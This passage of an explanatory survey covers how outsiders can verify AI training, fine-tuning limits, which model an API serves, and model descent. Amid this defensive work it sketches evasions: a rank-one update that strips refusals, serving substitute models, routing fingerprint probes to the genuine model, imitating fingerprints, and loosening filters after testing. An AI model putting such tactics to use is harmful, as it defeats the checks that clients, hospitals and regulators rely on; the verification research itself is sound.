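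*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that does most of the checking on the trainer's own machines. After each update, a program computes a fingerprint of the weights and links it to the previous record. It also replays a random sample of updates, 1% in the main tests. An outsider then checks the resulting certificate instead of repeating any training. On models of up to 2.02 billion weights, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model when the attacker spread the changes over the whole run. An attacker who cheated in only one update would escape a 1% replay 99% of the time.

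The trainer suspected of cheating also controls the machine that runs the program. The fast version that Liu and Sharma timed is obfuscated (scrambled to resist analysis), and they assume the trainer cannot forge its output. That assumption is a much weaker basis for trust than an exact replay by an outsider.

Even a complete replay cannot catch harmful data that the trainer declares. Someone who fine-tuned a model on insecure code and reported it would pass every check described here. A tester could at least use the record to decide what to look for.

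### Secure hardware

In principle, a secure chip could run the whole job and sign a statement of the starting weights, data, program and result. The main obstacle is memory, because fine-tuning has to store the weights, intermediate results for each batch, the direction in which to move each weight, and running averages of past moves. Jin, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that running the entire job inside secure hardware is impractical for large models. They instead train on ordinary hardware and use secure processors for spot checks.

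The method divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few training steps. During training, the provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the client their hashes. The client later picks blocks to check. A secure processor on the provider's side recomputes those blocks, compares the results with the saved numbers, and tells the client only whether the check passed. The client never sees the weights, so this would work for the closed-model version of the hospital's case.

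The team tested the system on real secure hardware with several open models and says it added little training time. But the comparison allows for rounding, which brings back the tolerance that weakened proof-of-learning. The checks also cover only a sample. The client has to trust the chip's maker, and the design assumes that nobody breaks into the secure processor.

A client who only wants to know whether the provider did any fine-tuning can use a simpler method. Jin and colleagues describe VTUNE, which plants hidden markers in the training data and tests the finished model for their effects. It can detect when a provider has returned the base model unchanged, but not when the provider has fine-tuned it badly.

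Secure hardware may be harder to accept between governments than between companies. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object that only a handful of firms make these chips, and that international verification cannot rest on any one firm's supply chain. They estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

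### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check training without trusting a chip or seeing the data. The trainer first publishes commitments, which, much like hashes, fix the weights and data without revealing them. The trainer then writes the calculations in a training step as equations and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy them.

Random tests let a verifier check a computation with much less work than repeating it. Suppose the trainer claims that multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices, A and B, gives C. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random list of 4,096 numbers, v, and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Real systems use a more elaborate test that also hides the matrices. For functions that are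 awkward to write as equations, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Producing the proof is the slow part. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as much harder to prove than producing a single answer, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected the proving times of earlier systems in *zkLLMPoT*. Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights, and another system took 328 seconds for a model with 3.5 million.

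LoRA makes the task easier because far fewer weights change. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved every part of a LoRA training step, including the weight update, on models of up to 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a proving time of about 250 seconds per step for the largest model. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would need almost three days of proving on top of the training.

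The calculation these systems prove also differs from the one the GPU ran. The proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while GPUs round their results, so the trainer has to convert the model first, and the proof covers the converted calculation. This seems tolerable if a client wants assurance that the fine-tuning followed the agreed recipe, but it is a gap if the aim is to show that a particular run took place.

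Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove each training step by proving only a finished model's test score. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. It then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the team reports that proving the score takes 131 seconds and checking the proof takes under half a second. These figures are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, not timings of a complete proof. They also exclude the one-time commitment, which would take roughly half an hour at the reported rate. Although the method's name includes "proof of training", it provides no evidence of how the model was trained, and the team warns against reading it as a guarantee of provenance.

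Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose the most ambitious plan, which is to verify the original training of the largest models. The trainer would publish hashes of the data, the model's design and its starting weights, and keep hashing intermediate results throughout the run. A device belonging to the auditor would separately hash the traffic between servers, making it harder to fabricate a run. The trainer would repeat any step the auditor picked and prove in zero knowledge that the results matched the hashes.

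They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model, and that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. They cite an earlier estimate that put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. The new figures are design targets, though the team has measured some components. The team lists thirteen open problems, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each word, both of which leading developers rely on heavily.

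One of the measured components is the overhead of exact repetition, which is 1.6% to 8.2% for a model of 7 billion weights. The slowdown for OPEN-1B is much larger, at fivefold, mainly because Donaghy and colleagues need identical results on any supported machine, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need them only on matching hardware.

| System | What a verifier can check | Largest model (weights) | Cost | Basis |
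|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step of the original training | 1.61 billion | About 5 times slower training | Measured |
| Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints and a replayed sample | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time | Measured, if nobody can forge the program's output |
| Xia and colleagues | A sample of fine-tuning steps | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for replay | 13% to 50% slower training at 7 billion | Measured |
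| Jin and colleagues | A sample of blocks, within a tolerance | Several open models | Low, by the team's account | Measured |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds per step | Measured |
| Liang and colleagues | The score of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus the commitment | Sum of measured parts |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | A sample of steps of the original training | 405 billion | 2% to 10% more | Design target |

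### Fine-Tuning Integrity

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, start from the narrower question of how much a derivative differs from its base model. For each weight matrix W in the base model, the update is ΔW = W′ − W, where W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning. A client and a provider agree in advance on a limit for each ΔW. The provider then proves that every update is within its limit, without revealing any weights.

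Anyone who has both files can subtract one from the other, so the proof is mainly useful to buyers and inspectors who cannot see the weights. They also need the base model's developer to publish a trustworthy commitment to that model.

The limit can apply to the norm of ΔW, its rank or its number of nonzero entries. The norm measures the overall size of the update and is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The rank is the smallest r for which ΔW equals a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. For example, an update that adds 3 to the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 matrix and 4 to the bottom-right entry has a norm of 5, a rank of 2 and two nonzero entries.

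LoRA produces low-rank updates by design. A rank-16 update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix is the product of a 4096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4096 matrix. These two matrices contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix. Their product can still change every entry in the full matrix by any amount. A rank limit therefore does not keep an update small, but Shang and Chen let a client combine it with the other limits.

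To prove the rank, the provider encodes W, W′, A and B as polynomials and commits to them. The claim that W′ − W = AB becomes an equation between polynomials. The verifier picks a random point, and the provider reveals the values there with proof that they come from the committed polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a false equation almost never passes.

To prove that few enough entries changed, the provider commits to a hidden list of positions and changes and proves that its length is within the limit. The verifier then assigns a random multiplier to every position in the matrix. Using these multipliers as weights, the provider proves that the weighted sum of W′ minus the weighted sum of W equals the weighted sum of the listed changes. If the list omitted a change, the two sides would almost certainly be unequal.

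For the norm certificate, the verifier randomly assigns a plus or minus sign to every entry of ΔW, and the provider proves that the sum of the signed entries is below a threshold. They repeat this with many patterns of signs. In the 2 × 2 example, the sum is 7, 1, −1 or −7, and the squares of these average 25, which is the square of the norm.

The published argument for the norm certificate has gaps. It defines the limit using the spectral norm, the most by which a matrix can stretch any vector, but the random-sign test measures the norm defined above. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, that norm can be up to 64 times the spectral norm, so an honest provider could stay within the limit and still fail the test. The threshold is also too high. At the confidence level Shang and Chen report, it is more than six times the limit, and by their own inequality an update 10% over the limit would almost always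 pass, yet they report that the system rejects such updates. Averaging the squared totals would give a much more precise test. The other two certificates do not depend on this argument.

In Shang and Chen's tests of the system on one GPU, making the proofs took 8.2 minutes for a language model with 7 billion weights, 12 seconds for an image model and 0.8 seconds for a small six-layer network.

| Certificate | Size | Time to verify |
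|---|---|---|
| Norm, one layer | 20 to 40 KB | 14 milliseconds |
| Rank of at most 8, one matrix | 4 to 10 KB | 5 milliseconds |
| At most 100 changed entries, one block | 3 to 5 KB | 9 milliseconds |
| Whole language model | 3.8 MB | 310 milliseconds |

A general-purpose proof of the same facts about the language model would exceed 1 GB. The time needed, 8.2 minutes, does not depend on the length of training. Liao and colleagues' method takes about as long to prove two training steps, though on a larger model. Shang and Chen still regard models with 70 billion or more weights as an engineering challenge. They also prove that, without cryptographic assumptions, a proof about updates with no such structure would have to be about as long as the model.

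When several parties modify a model in turn, the rank limits add up, so ten updates of rank 16 can have a combined rank of 160. Every firm in a chain could pass its own check while the final model ended up far from the first. Compression causes a different problem. It rounds nearly every weight, which leaves almost every entry of ΔW nonzero and its rank usually close to the maximum. The hospital's supplier would therefore have to get its rank certificate before compressing the model and provide other evidence for the compression, such as an exact rebuild.

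### Why a small change can be unsafe

Shang and Chen argue that these limits make attacks harder, because planting a backdoor or removing safeguards usually takes a larger, denser or higher-rank update than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true of typical attacks, but their experiments tested whether the system catches updates over the limit, not whether updates within it are safe. They also state that the certificates do not cover the model's behaviour.

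Some harmful changes require only a low-rank update. Suppose a model's refusals depend on one pattern in the output of a matrix W, represented by a unit vector u. The update ΔW = −uuᵀW removes that pattern from all of the matrix's output. This update has rank one, so a rank-16 limit would not prevent it. Real models may not store refusals this simply.

A change with a small norm is not much more reassuring. A language model chooses each word by comparing scores, so a tiny change can reverse the outcome when refusing and complying are almost tied. Liu and Tsai's tampering with the numbers for a single word is an example, and a limit on the number of changed entries would probably have allowed it too.

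Shang and Chen's method for choosing the limits makes the problem worse. They suggest running ordinary fine-tuning several times, measuring the updates, and setting the limit at two to three times the observed norm. But ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, as Seth and colleagues found with medical consultations, so a limit set this way would allow the kind of change that should worry the hospital.

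Large updates can also be harmless. In many networks, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes thousands of weights but leaves every output the same, apart from rounding.

The certificates are more useful for narrowing the search for the cause of a fault. If a policy requires most of the model to stay frozen and the supplier proves that it complied, an investigator can concentrate on the layers that changed. The hospital still needs safety tests of W′, with a commitment that ties the results to the weights in the certificate. The supplier could use Liang and colleagues' method to prove the test score while keeping those weights secret, but the auditor would still have to know enough about the training to ask the right questions.

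## Checking which model a service is running

A certificate describes a model's files, but most people use a model through an application programming interface (API), which takes in text and returns text. In the closed-model version of the hospital's case, the developer could hold a valid certificate for the derivative it tested but use a different model to answer the nurses.

Providers have ordinary commercial reasons to change what they serve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to save money on a request: answering with a smaller or older model, storing the weights with fewer digits, dropping the start of a long conversation, shortening the model's reasoning, or resending an old answer to a similar question. A customer will rarely notice any of these changes from a single reply.

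### Audits of commercial endpoints

The clearest evidence that services substitute one model for another comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send requests. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

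The team tested 24 endpoints at three popular services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, in which a program guesses the model from its answers to chosen questions. Another three differed substantially from the official model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the resellers. On safety tests, some endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model, and others scored nearly twice as high for harm.

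Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint matching another model supports a charge of substitution but does not prove it. They do not extend their results to the other 14 services, and the results are poor evidence about developers' own APIs.

Deviations can also occur when nobody swaps the model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared endpoints at different providers that offered the same model. Their test, IRIS, flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to compression and low-level GPU programs. A provider in this position has named the model correctly, but the original safety tests may not apply to the version it serves.

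### How FlashProve works

In November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for "provable inference" (inference means running a trained model to get an answer). FlashProve lets a provider prove that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with about 400 billion weights, roughly 17 billion of them active for each token (a word or part of a word).

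The provider first converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, as in the zero-knowledge proofs of training, and then publishes a commitment to the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), this took about 39 minutes for Maverick, and a client downloads 6.5 MB. The provider has to replace the commitment after at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026).

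A client then sends a prompt and receives a reply. To prove that the model produced the reply, the provider runs the text through the whole-number version of the model and records the intermediate results. As with proofs of training, equations and lookup tables describe the calculation. The provider encodes the recorded numbers with an error-correcting code, so that even one false number changes entries throughout a much longer list. It then hashes the list and reveals the entries at a few positions it cannot choose. These entries would almost certainly expose a false calculation.

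The client's program takes the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, and accepts or rejects the claim. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and does not require a GPU.

One H100, a high-end NVIDIA GPU, can make the proof at about 110 tokens per second. Per GPU, this takes 70 to 95 times as long as processing the same text as a prompt with vLLM, a widely used serving program. The overhead should be smaller relative to writing a long reply, because a model can read many tokens at once but normally writes them one at a time.

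Earlier systems were far slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. FlashProve's rate works out at about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it proves many requests together. Clients could reduce the overhead further by waiting until they receive the replies, then requesting proofs for only a random sample. Proving one request in a hundred would add an overhead of roughly 70% to 95% to prompt processing.

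### What a valid FlashProve proof covers

By default, a proof covers one token and shows that the committed model ranks it highest as the next token, given the text so far. An optional rule checks every token of a stored reply but allows limited departures from the model's top choices. The team found no measurable difference in speed between the two, presumably because the prover has to work through the whole text anyway. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose words, and that a reply someone has cut short will pass as a shorter reply.

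As Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the client also has to get the commitment from a trusted party, because a dishonest service could publish a commitment to the cheaper model and give a valid proof for every answer. A provenance certificate could link the commitment to the model the client expects. For the hospital, the certificate would have to link the tested weights to the whole-number version, and that version to the commitment, with a signed record of the conversion.

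The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's security. It also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and the prover has not been formally verified. A mistake in the prover should not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, though it could expose information about the weights.

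FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Someone who measures how long the proofs take might also learn something about the weights, a risk the team left to future work. The repository describes the software as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has not announced any plan to use it in its commercial Claude services.

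Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, and that regulators could require services to run only approved models. Both uses depend on being able to show that the model in the proof is the one the service is running.

### The whole-number model and ordinary serving

Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, which is standard on GPUs and rounds in different places from the whole-number version. These rounding differences can change the next word when two candidates have nearly equal scores.

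Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number model and the 16-bit original had different top-choice tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If disagreements occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand attempts. In the FlashProve team's own test, none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point serving matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position, so an honest provider would have failed the strict check every time.

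A looser check rejects fewer genuine replies, but a pass then shows only that the committed model could plausibly have written the text. Related models often produce the same words, so a loose check could accept text from a cheaper model, or a genuine reply in which an attacker has changed a few words.

A provider could instead serve the whole-number model to its customers. Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai and has built a rival system called Sable, wrote a serving program for this purpose. It generated text from Qwen2.5-32B about as fast as a standard 8-bit version when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of the standard version's speed when handling 32 at once.

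The conversion reduced accuracy somewhat. Sable's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the 16-bit original's, compared with 0.7% for the standard 8-bit version. On two newer Qwen models, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. A provider could run the safety tests on the whole-number version before release, rather than rely on results from a version that uses different arithmetic.

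A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where the model stopped. But it does not hide the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so the system suits open-weight models.

Song takes the opposite approach in FlashProve-Next, an independent project that leaves ordinary floating-point serving unchanged. The provider records the numbers passing between parts of the model and later proves that a random sample of the calculations were each correct to within a small rounding tolerance. Because every check starts from the recorded inputs, rounding differences do not build up from one part of the model to the next.

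Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic cheating usually affects more of the computation, since sending a request to a cheaper model makes almost all of it wrong. That is a reasonable assumption about a provider trying to save money, but it doesn't cover an attacker who wants to change a single detail in a response, such as a dosage.

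| System | Main test | What a proof covers | Are the weights hidden? | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, 1,024 tokens | One token by default, every token under a looser rule | Yes | About 19 MB | 17 seconds on 24 threads |
| Sable | 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | The whole reply | No | About 141 MB | 19 seconds on one core |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion weights | A random sample of the computation | Intended, but the security proof is incomplete | About 8 MB | About 10 milliseconds |

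### Repeating the request

An auditor who already has the weights can rerun the request instead of using a cryptographic proof. But the same prompt can produce different replies, even when the model always picks the most likely next word. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can change the rounding. A rounding difference can change one word of the reply, and the words after it can then change too.

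To make replies repeatable, the provider must use software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it is handling, and must record the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. An auditor with the same software and a compatible machine can then repeat the request and check that the text is identical. Any mismatch means that the weights, the settings, the input or the software differed.

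The auditor can check a small sample. If a provider substitutes another model in 10% of replies, repeating 44 randomly chosen requests gives a 99% chance of including at least one substituted reply. If the provider does so in 1% of replies, the auditor would need to repeat 459 requests. These numbers assume that a substitute's reply always differs from the real one, so one-word answers make poor tests.

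Solberg's 79% serving speed is a rough guide to the overhead of an exact service under load, which is far less than the overhead of proving every reply. But the check requires the model's weights, hidden instructions and seed, and Song points out that customers of a closed model have none of these. An official auditor on the developer's premises could have all three, but everyone else would have to trust that auditor. If a hosting company ran an open-weight model and disclosed its settings, anyone with enough hardware could do the check.

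Providers that do not want deterministic software can use an approximate version of the same check. In *TOPLOC*, the server stores compact hashes of the model's intermediate results, and an auditor with the weights recomputes them, allowing for rounding. The hashes take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full numbers from an 8-billion-weight Llama model. In its makers' tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. The auditor still needs the weights, and the allowance for rounding could hide small changes.

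### Fingerprints taken through the interface

Behavioural fingerprinting needs only a model's replies. IRIS asks a model for random numbers or short strings of random digits, a task that language models do badly and in characteristic ways. Its makers collect answers from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then train a program on 179 features of those answers, such as how often each symbol appears and how long it repeats. The program scores a suspect endpoint's answers by how atypical they are of the trusted one, and flags the endpoint if the average score exceeds a threshold that a genuine endpoint would seldom cross.

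Zhang, Zhang and Qin report a score of 0.99 on a set of related Qwen3 models. A score of 1 means substitutes always look more suspicious than the genuine model, and 0.5 means chance. They also tested a provider that substitutes another model in only 30% of replies. IRIS detected this 85% of the time on average and falsely flagged 1.7% of honest endpoints. That result excludes pairs of models whose answers were too similar to separate reliably.

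A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false accusations when most providers are honest. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, and providers are cheating in this way on 50 of them. At the reported rates, the auditor would catch about 42 of the 50 and wrongly flag 16 of the other 950, so more than a quarter of the alarms would be false.

Real endpoints also differ for legitimate reasons. Providers choose their own temperature (how random the model's word choices are), default instructions and serving software, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing an endpoint with a single reference setup can make these choices look like substitution. The 14 flagged pairs in the IRIS audit count as successes for a hospital that wants the exact version it tested, but as false alarms for a customer who only wants to know whether the endpoint runs the advertised model.

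Regulators usually need to know the exact version too, as Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLIPS*. They tested 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models, varying the temperature, instructions and level of compression, and asked each for random sequences of two symbols. From 32 replies, their method identified the right configuration 77% of the time, while an adapted version of LLMmap, an earlier fingerprinting method, managed at most 33%. Like many tests of descent, LLMmap is designed to recognise a model despite later changes, and in its original form it usually mistook models with their refusals removed for the safe originals.

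FLIPS did much worse with configurations missing from its library. When these made up 10% of the total, it flagged 41% of them as new, and only 23% of its flags were correct. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because a provider that quietly changes its settings will probably choose some that the regulator has never recorded.

Richardeau and colleagues also assume that the provider does not try to defeat the test. A dishonest provider could recognise requests for random sequences and send only those to the genuine model. The IRIS paper cites another attack, GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate the expected fingerprint. Fingerprints are therefore best used as a cheap way to decide which endpoints to investigate, and are weak evidence for withdrawing a licence or alleging fraud.

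### Different behaviour from the same weights

Even a perfect check of the weights misses much of what determines a reply. Most services put a system prompt, a set of instructions the customer may never see, before the customer's text. Editing the prompt changes the model's input but not its weights. Richardeau and colleagues cite experiments in which system prompts made models safer, more harmful or more partisan, and others in which raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 shifted benchmark scores by as much as 10%.

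Suppose the developer tells the hospital's assistant to keep its answers short. The assistant might start leaving out warnings about drug interactions, while the hash of its weights still matches the certificate. An auditor using exact recomputation would detect the change if they expected the old instructions, but not if the provider gave them the new ones. FlashProve's checker needs the prompt as well as the reply, so a provider with secret instructions would probably have to disclose them or leave the reply unproved.

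Song's design addresses this by including the hidden instructions, the sampling rule and the model's tool templates in the public commitment. The provider can keep them secret but cannot change them without publishing a new commitment. A hospital that saw the new commitment could repeat its safety tests, even without knowing what had changed.

Filters are harder to cover because they often run as separate models. One filter might block a dangerous request before it reaches the main model, and another might withhold the reply. The first version of FlashProve-Next leaves out these external classifiers, though Song suggests giving each its own commitment. The commitments would also have to cover the threshold for blocking a request and the rule for what happens next. Otherwise the developer could loosen a filter after the hospital's tests, and the assistant could then answer requests that were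 blocked during testing while every reply still came with a valid proof.

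## Testing a model's descent when there is no certificate

Suppose the hospital's supplier has no certificate and says that it trained its assistant from scratch. An investigator can look for signs of descent in the assistant itself, because a derivative usually keeps many of its base model's behaviors and much of the fine structure of its weights.

A provenance test can show that two models are too similar for coincidence. It usually can't show which one came first, what anyone did to the weights in between, or whether both descend from a third model. Investigators need release dates and other records to settle those questions.

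### From similarity to evidence

The investigator starts from the null hypothesis that someone trained model B independently of model A, then calculates how often two independent models would look at least as similar as A and B do. That frequency is the p-value. If it is very small, the investigator rejects the null hypothesis.

Similarity alone is weak evidence of descent, because almost any competent model completes "The capital of France is" the same way. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) therefore compare the suspect with control models that do similar work but are not its ancestors. They send every model the same short random prompts and record only the next token each predicts. Two models' agreement is the share of prompts on which they predict the same token.

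Suppose B agrees with A on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 50%. If the true rates were equal, the best estimate of both would be the average, 56%. The standard error, roughly the gap that chance typically produces, would be √(0.56 × 0.44 × 2/1,000), or about 0.022. The observed gap of 0.12 is 5.4 times as large. Statisticians call this ratio z, and chance would produce a z of 5.4 or more about three times in 100 million.

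This simple formula treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. Both come from the same set, so a paired test is more accurate and usually gives a larger z. If B agreed with both models on 400 prompts, with A alone on 220 and with the control alone on 100, the paired z would be (220 − 100)/√320, or 6.7. Nikolić and colleagues use the simple version, repeat it for every control, tighten the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons, and report descent only if A beats all the controls.

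However, the calculation tests a narrower hypothesis than the investigator's original one. It shows that A resembles B more than the controls do, but two independent models can also be unusually similar because their developers used the same data. Using more prompts doesn't solve this. On a collection of 531 small models, Nikolić and colleagues found 56% of the true descendants with 500 prompts and 77% with 2,000, but the share of matches that were correct fell from 95% to 92% because the test had begun to pick up weaker similarities that had other causes.

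*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of the problem. Two small Pythia models, trained separately on nearly the same text, agreed on 80% of prompts. A fine-tuned version of one of them agreed with it on only 77%, and the closest control on 65%. The agreement test would have declared the two independent models related, with a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. The prompts came from text that all the models had probably seen, which may have made the result worse. A control trained on the same text would have exposed the mistake, but an investigator who doesn't know A's training data can't easily choose one.

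### Scanning a million pairs

A match is much more likely to be correct when an investigator tests one suspect model against one likely parent than when a platform compares every model with every other. About 1,415 models make a million pairs. Suppose 1,000 of those pairs are related, and the test finds 88% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the unrelated pairs. The scan then returns 880 true matches and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its nearly 11,000 matches are correct.

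A stricter threshold helps only if someone knows its false-match rate. To expect only one false match in the scan, the platform would need a rate of one in a million. Researchers cannot tell whether the rate is that low from tests on a few hundred unrelated pairs.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by judging all the candidates together. The method measures the suspect's distance from each candidate and checks whether the closest is closer than one would expect if all were equally distant. It estimates what to expect by repeatedly shuffling the distances among the candidates within each prompt. If the closest candidate stands out, the method moves it into a set of likely ancestors and tests the rest again, until no remaining candidate stands out.

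This method also suits a model with several ancestors, such as the hospital's. When the team hid two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the final set included both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members. Earlier methods, which judge each candidate separately, produced more false matches as the pool grew.

The 455 models in that study had at most 3 billion weights. The method's main guarantee covers only the risk of missing a true ancestor, while a company accused of copying cares more about the risk of a false match. Qiu and colleagues also prove that their method can recover the exact set of true ancestors, but only if every true ancestor is closer to the suspect model than any unrelated candidate is. The Pythia example gives some reason to doubt that this always holds.

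### Exact tests from the randomness in training

Training involves random choices, and two tests use them to calculate an exact p-value without relying on a choice of control models.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether model B descends from model A, using the random numbers that fill a model's weights before training starts. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order, so unit 17 could just as well have been unit 3,000. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in place. The test pairs each unit of A with a similar unit of B. If B descends from A, A's unit 17 will usually pair with B's unit 17. If B had its own random start, the pairing is a random shuffle, even if the two models were trained on the same data. A random shuffle of just ten units would put them all in the right place about once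 in 3.6 million tries.

The team compared 21 models of the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its base model. The team also used the test to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

The exact test works only on models with the same architecture, and someone can defeat it by disguising a copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a second version that first matches corresponding parts of the two models. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results looked random across 141 unrelated pairs and were almost zero for every related pair. It also works across architectures, and the team used it to trace each layer of a 3-billion-weight Llama model to the layer of an 8-billion-weight model from which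 Meta had derived it.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use a different random choice, the order in which A's developer shuffled the training data. A model assigns slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its training than to text from early on, and its derivatives inherit this pattern. A's developer measures the probabilities B assigns to a sample of A's training passages and checks whether they rise for passages that came later in A's training. An independent model's probabilities should not follow A's training order, even if both developers used the same text.

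The team tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The three weakest results among the Pythia models came from versions that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test takes many queries because the correlation is tiny. The team estimated that these queries would cost about $180 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices.

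The same test exposed a probable error in a model's documentation. The makers of one widely studied Pythia model report that they removed duplicates from its training data, but the model's probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10^-60).

The test requires A's training data in its original order, which few developers publish. An outsider can ask for part of that data, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose only the order of the Wikipedia articles.

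### Shared mistakes and refusals

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests descent by looking for shared mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 to which model A confidently gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and to which an unrelated model seldom gives that answer. In one example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions gave 39 of the original's 40 wrong answers. A smaller model from a later Qwen generation gave 10, about as many as random guessing among four options would produce.

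On 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Nikolić and colleagues' test detected 19.4% under the same conditions. Most of that gap arose because some models received prompts as plain text and others received them formatted as a chat. With plain text throughout, Stemma detected 89.8% and the best rival 81.6%. Only 672 of the pairs were unrelated, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to about seven false matches. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing attribution or enforcement on a Stemma score alone.

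*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models by their 20 most likely next tokens after each of 250 fixed prompts. Tests on 32 models with documented histories showed that shared training data can produce as much overlap as shared weights. Independent models trained on identical data had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases and 0.22 for models with no known connection. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, and a correction for shared vocabulary lowers them to 0.35 and 0.33. Even so, an investigator cannot tell from a high score whether two models share weights or only training data.

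TokenPrint is more useful for drawing up a shortlist. DeepSeek made five small models by fine-tuning published ones from other developers. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first for one of the five and second for the other four. In most of those four cases, a close relative of the true base, such as another fine-tuned version of it, scored slightly higher.

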